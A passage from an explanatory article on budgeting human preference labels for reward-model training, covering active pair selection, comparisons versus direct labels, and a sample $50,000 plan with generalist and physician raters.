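The researchers tested the method on PRISM by choosing 5,000 labels to train the last layer of a reward model, which then picked the best of two to four responses. People gave the chosen responses an average score of 69.7 out of 100, compared with 68.7 when the researchers chose pairs and raters at random. With larger batches, the advantage was half a point. Most of the advantage probably came from choosing the raters, since choosing only the pairs did slightly worse than random selection. An uncertainty-based method scored 66.2. The researchers had estimated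 the raters' reliability from existing ratings, which a new project wouldn't have.

#### The risk of selecting noise

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that D-optimal design can waste labels on pairs whose winner is already clear. Suppose response A's estimated lead over response B is 3 ± 2 points in one pair and 0.1 ± 0.6 in another. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole range is above zero, so A almost certainly wins. Either response could win the second pair. Zhao and Jun therefore compare the uncertainty with the size of the gap and favour near-ties. They report that this improved reward models' accuracy on both simulated data and real preference datasets.

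Collecting more ratings on near-ties can waste the budget, because many stay near-ties however many people judge them. If the true gap is 0.1, raters split 52.5–47.5, and it takes about 1,500 ratings to be confident which response is preferred. Even then, the answer would be almost useless, because people like the two responses nearly equally. Zhao and Jun's guarantees assume that every pair has a winner, but the number of labels needed grows rapidly as the gaps shrink.

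Other experiments suggest that selecting pairs is often not worth the trouble. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with up to 7 billion parameters by DPO on the models' own responses. Their selection method picked the prompts on which the model was most uncertain and, for each, the pairs with the largest predicted gap. It did not consistently beat random choice, and it made each round of labelling and training take about 20 times as long. It prevented some training runs from ruining one small model's general abilities, but this benefit mostly disappeared with stronger models.

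AI judges supplied the labels in that experiment. Extra computing time matters less when a human label costs several dollars, but a method that doesn't improve the model still isn't worth using. Oh et al. tested only one selection method, so others may work better.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), methods designed to find the best responses did worse than random selection because they paired responses of similar quality. Methods that selected pairs with a clear difference in quality did better. This fits the earlier calculation that a pair is most informative when about 92% of raters prefer the same response. However, one simple method of this kind worked well for DPO but was much worse than random selection for training reward models.

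A sensible default is to choose about four fifths of the pairs at random from real use and the rest from pairs on which several reward models or AI judges disagree. Only the random pairs can give a fair estimate of the reward model's accuracy. If repeated ratings of one of the disputed pairs keep splitting evenly, the collector should stop paying for more ratings of it.

### Direct labels or preferences

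A rater can compare two responses or judge one directly, for example by giving the correct answer or a score. Comparisons are usually cheaper. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, worked out how to divide a budget between the two. In their setup, two AI models guess a value for each item. A person can say which guess is closer or, at a higher price, supply the true value. Preferences are worth buying when:

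price of a true label / price of a preference > information from a true label / information from a preference

The collector should buy some preferences if a true label provides four times as much information as a preference but costs more than four times as much.

Preferences can't replace true labels entirely, however cheap they are. Suppose two models score an essay 6 and 8 out of 10, but it deserves a 3. A rater who says that 6 is closer is right, but nobody learns that both scores are too high. Dong and colleagues prove that if true labels contain information that preferences lack, the error in their estimate grows without limit as the share of true labels approaches zero.

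The researchers tested the method on 5,512 online requests that people had scored for politeness. It estimated the link between politeness and words such as "maybe" more precisely than spending the whole budget on true scores. They derived the preferences from the human scores rather than asking people to compare the guesses, so real preferences would probably contain more errors. They also estimated a statistic rather than training a reward model. The general point should still apply to preference data, because a comparison can't show that both responses are unacceptable. Asking raters to mark serious faults as well as choose a winner adds this information without a separate project.

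### A $50,000 plan

Suppose a US health insurer's app has an assistant that explains bills, letters and appointments in English, usually in a paragraph or two. The company wants raters to apply its own policies, so it doesn't need representative quotas. Trained generalists can check an answer against the customer's plan in about four minutes. At $31 an hour plus a 40% vendor markup, each rating costs about $2.90. The second column shows the same budget for an assistant that advises people on symptoms and medicines, which requires physicians as raters, at $63 a rating.

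| Use of the money | Generalists | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Rater trial | 40 candidates × 30 pairs: $3,480 | 8 candidates × 15 pairs, also used as the pilot: $7,560 |
| Pilot | 200 pairs × 5 raters: $2,900 | Included above |
| Test set | 500 pairs × 5 raters: $7,250 | 100 pairs × 2 raters, with a third on 30 pairs: $14,490 |
| Training pairs, one rater each | 8,500: $24,650 | 200: $12,600 |
| Second ratings | 850: $2,465 | None |
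| Writing rubrics | None | 25 hours: $6,300 |
| AI labels at $0.02 | 100,000: $2,000 | 100,000: $2,000 |
| Final comparison | 600 ratings: $1,740 | 60 ratings: $3,780 |
| Reserve | $5,515 | $3,270 |
| Total | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The company keeps about 25 of the 40 generalists. In the pilot, they judge 200 pairs. For each pair, they pick a winner, say how strongly they prefer it and mark any serious fault, such as a wrong amount or deadline. The designers judge the same pairs. If the raters often disagree with the designers, the designers rewrite the instructions and pay for a second pilot from the reserve.

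**Prompts.** Most prompts come from the logs of users who agreed to this use, sampled in proportion to real use. Invented names and account numbers replace the real ones. The current model writes two responses to each prompt, one in its usual style and one with an instruction to be brief. Preparing a pair costs far less than $6.67, the price of 2.3 ratings, so each training pair gets one rater. A tenth of the pairs get a second rater so the company can track how often raters agree.

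The 500 pairs in the test set come from users whose prompts are not in the training data. If the reward model's accuracy is around 80%, the margin of error is about ±3.5 percentage points.

**Training.** Raters label 1,700 pairs a week for five weeks. The first batch is random, and in each later batch a fifth of the pairs are ones on which the reward model and an AI judge disagree. The human labels also serve as examples for the AI judge, which labels the other 100,000 pairs. If the company discards a quarter of the human labels, it keeps about 6,400.

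**Stopping rule.** After three weeks, the company checks whether more human labels are still helping. It divides its 3,800 or so usable pairs into five parts and tests on each part in turn, after training one reward model on all the other pairs and another on half of them. The separate test set is too small for this check, because doubling the data may add only a point of accuracy. If the larger training set adds less than half a point, the company stops collecting labels. At that rate, continuing would cost $10,846 for about three quarters of a doubling, or more than $29,000 per point. The measured gain has a margin of error of about ±1 point if the two reward models disagree on 10% of pairs, so a result near the threshold is weak evidence. Setting the threshold in advance at least prevents the team from explaining away a disappointing result.

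In the final comparison, raters who supplied no training data judge the old and new models' answers to 600 new prompts. The win rate has a margin of error of ±4 points, so 55% would be convincing evidence of an improvement.

The whole $50,000 would buy fewer than 800 physician ratings, too few to train a reward model on their own. The physicians therefore mainly guide the AI judge. They spend 25 hours writing rubrics for common topics, such as when to send someone to an emergency department. They then check 200 AI labels, half chosen at random and half flagged as suspicious by a second model. If 10 of the 100 random labels are wrong, the error rate among all the AI labels is probably between 5% and 18%.

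The physician test set has a margin of about ±8 points and can only reveal large problems, so the stopping rule depends on how often physicians overturn the AI judge. If they overturn at most two of the first 50 suspicious labels, they stop checking suspicious labels and spend the remaining time on topics the rubrics don't cover. The true overturn rate among suspicious labels could still be as high as 14%. The final comparison has a margin of ±13 points, so it is mainly useful for finding dangerous answers, rather than measuring a small improvement.

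If only some of the assistant's answers contain medical advice, the company should send just those to physicians. Even a rough filter for medical questions would soon save more than it costs.
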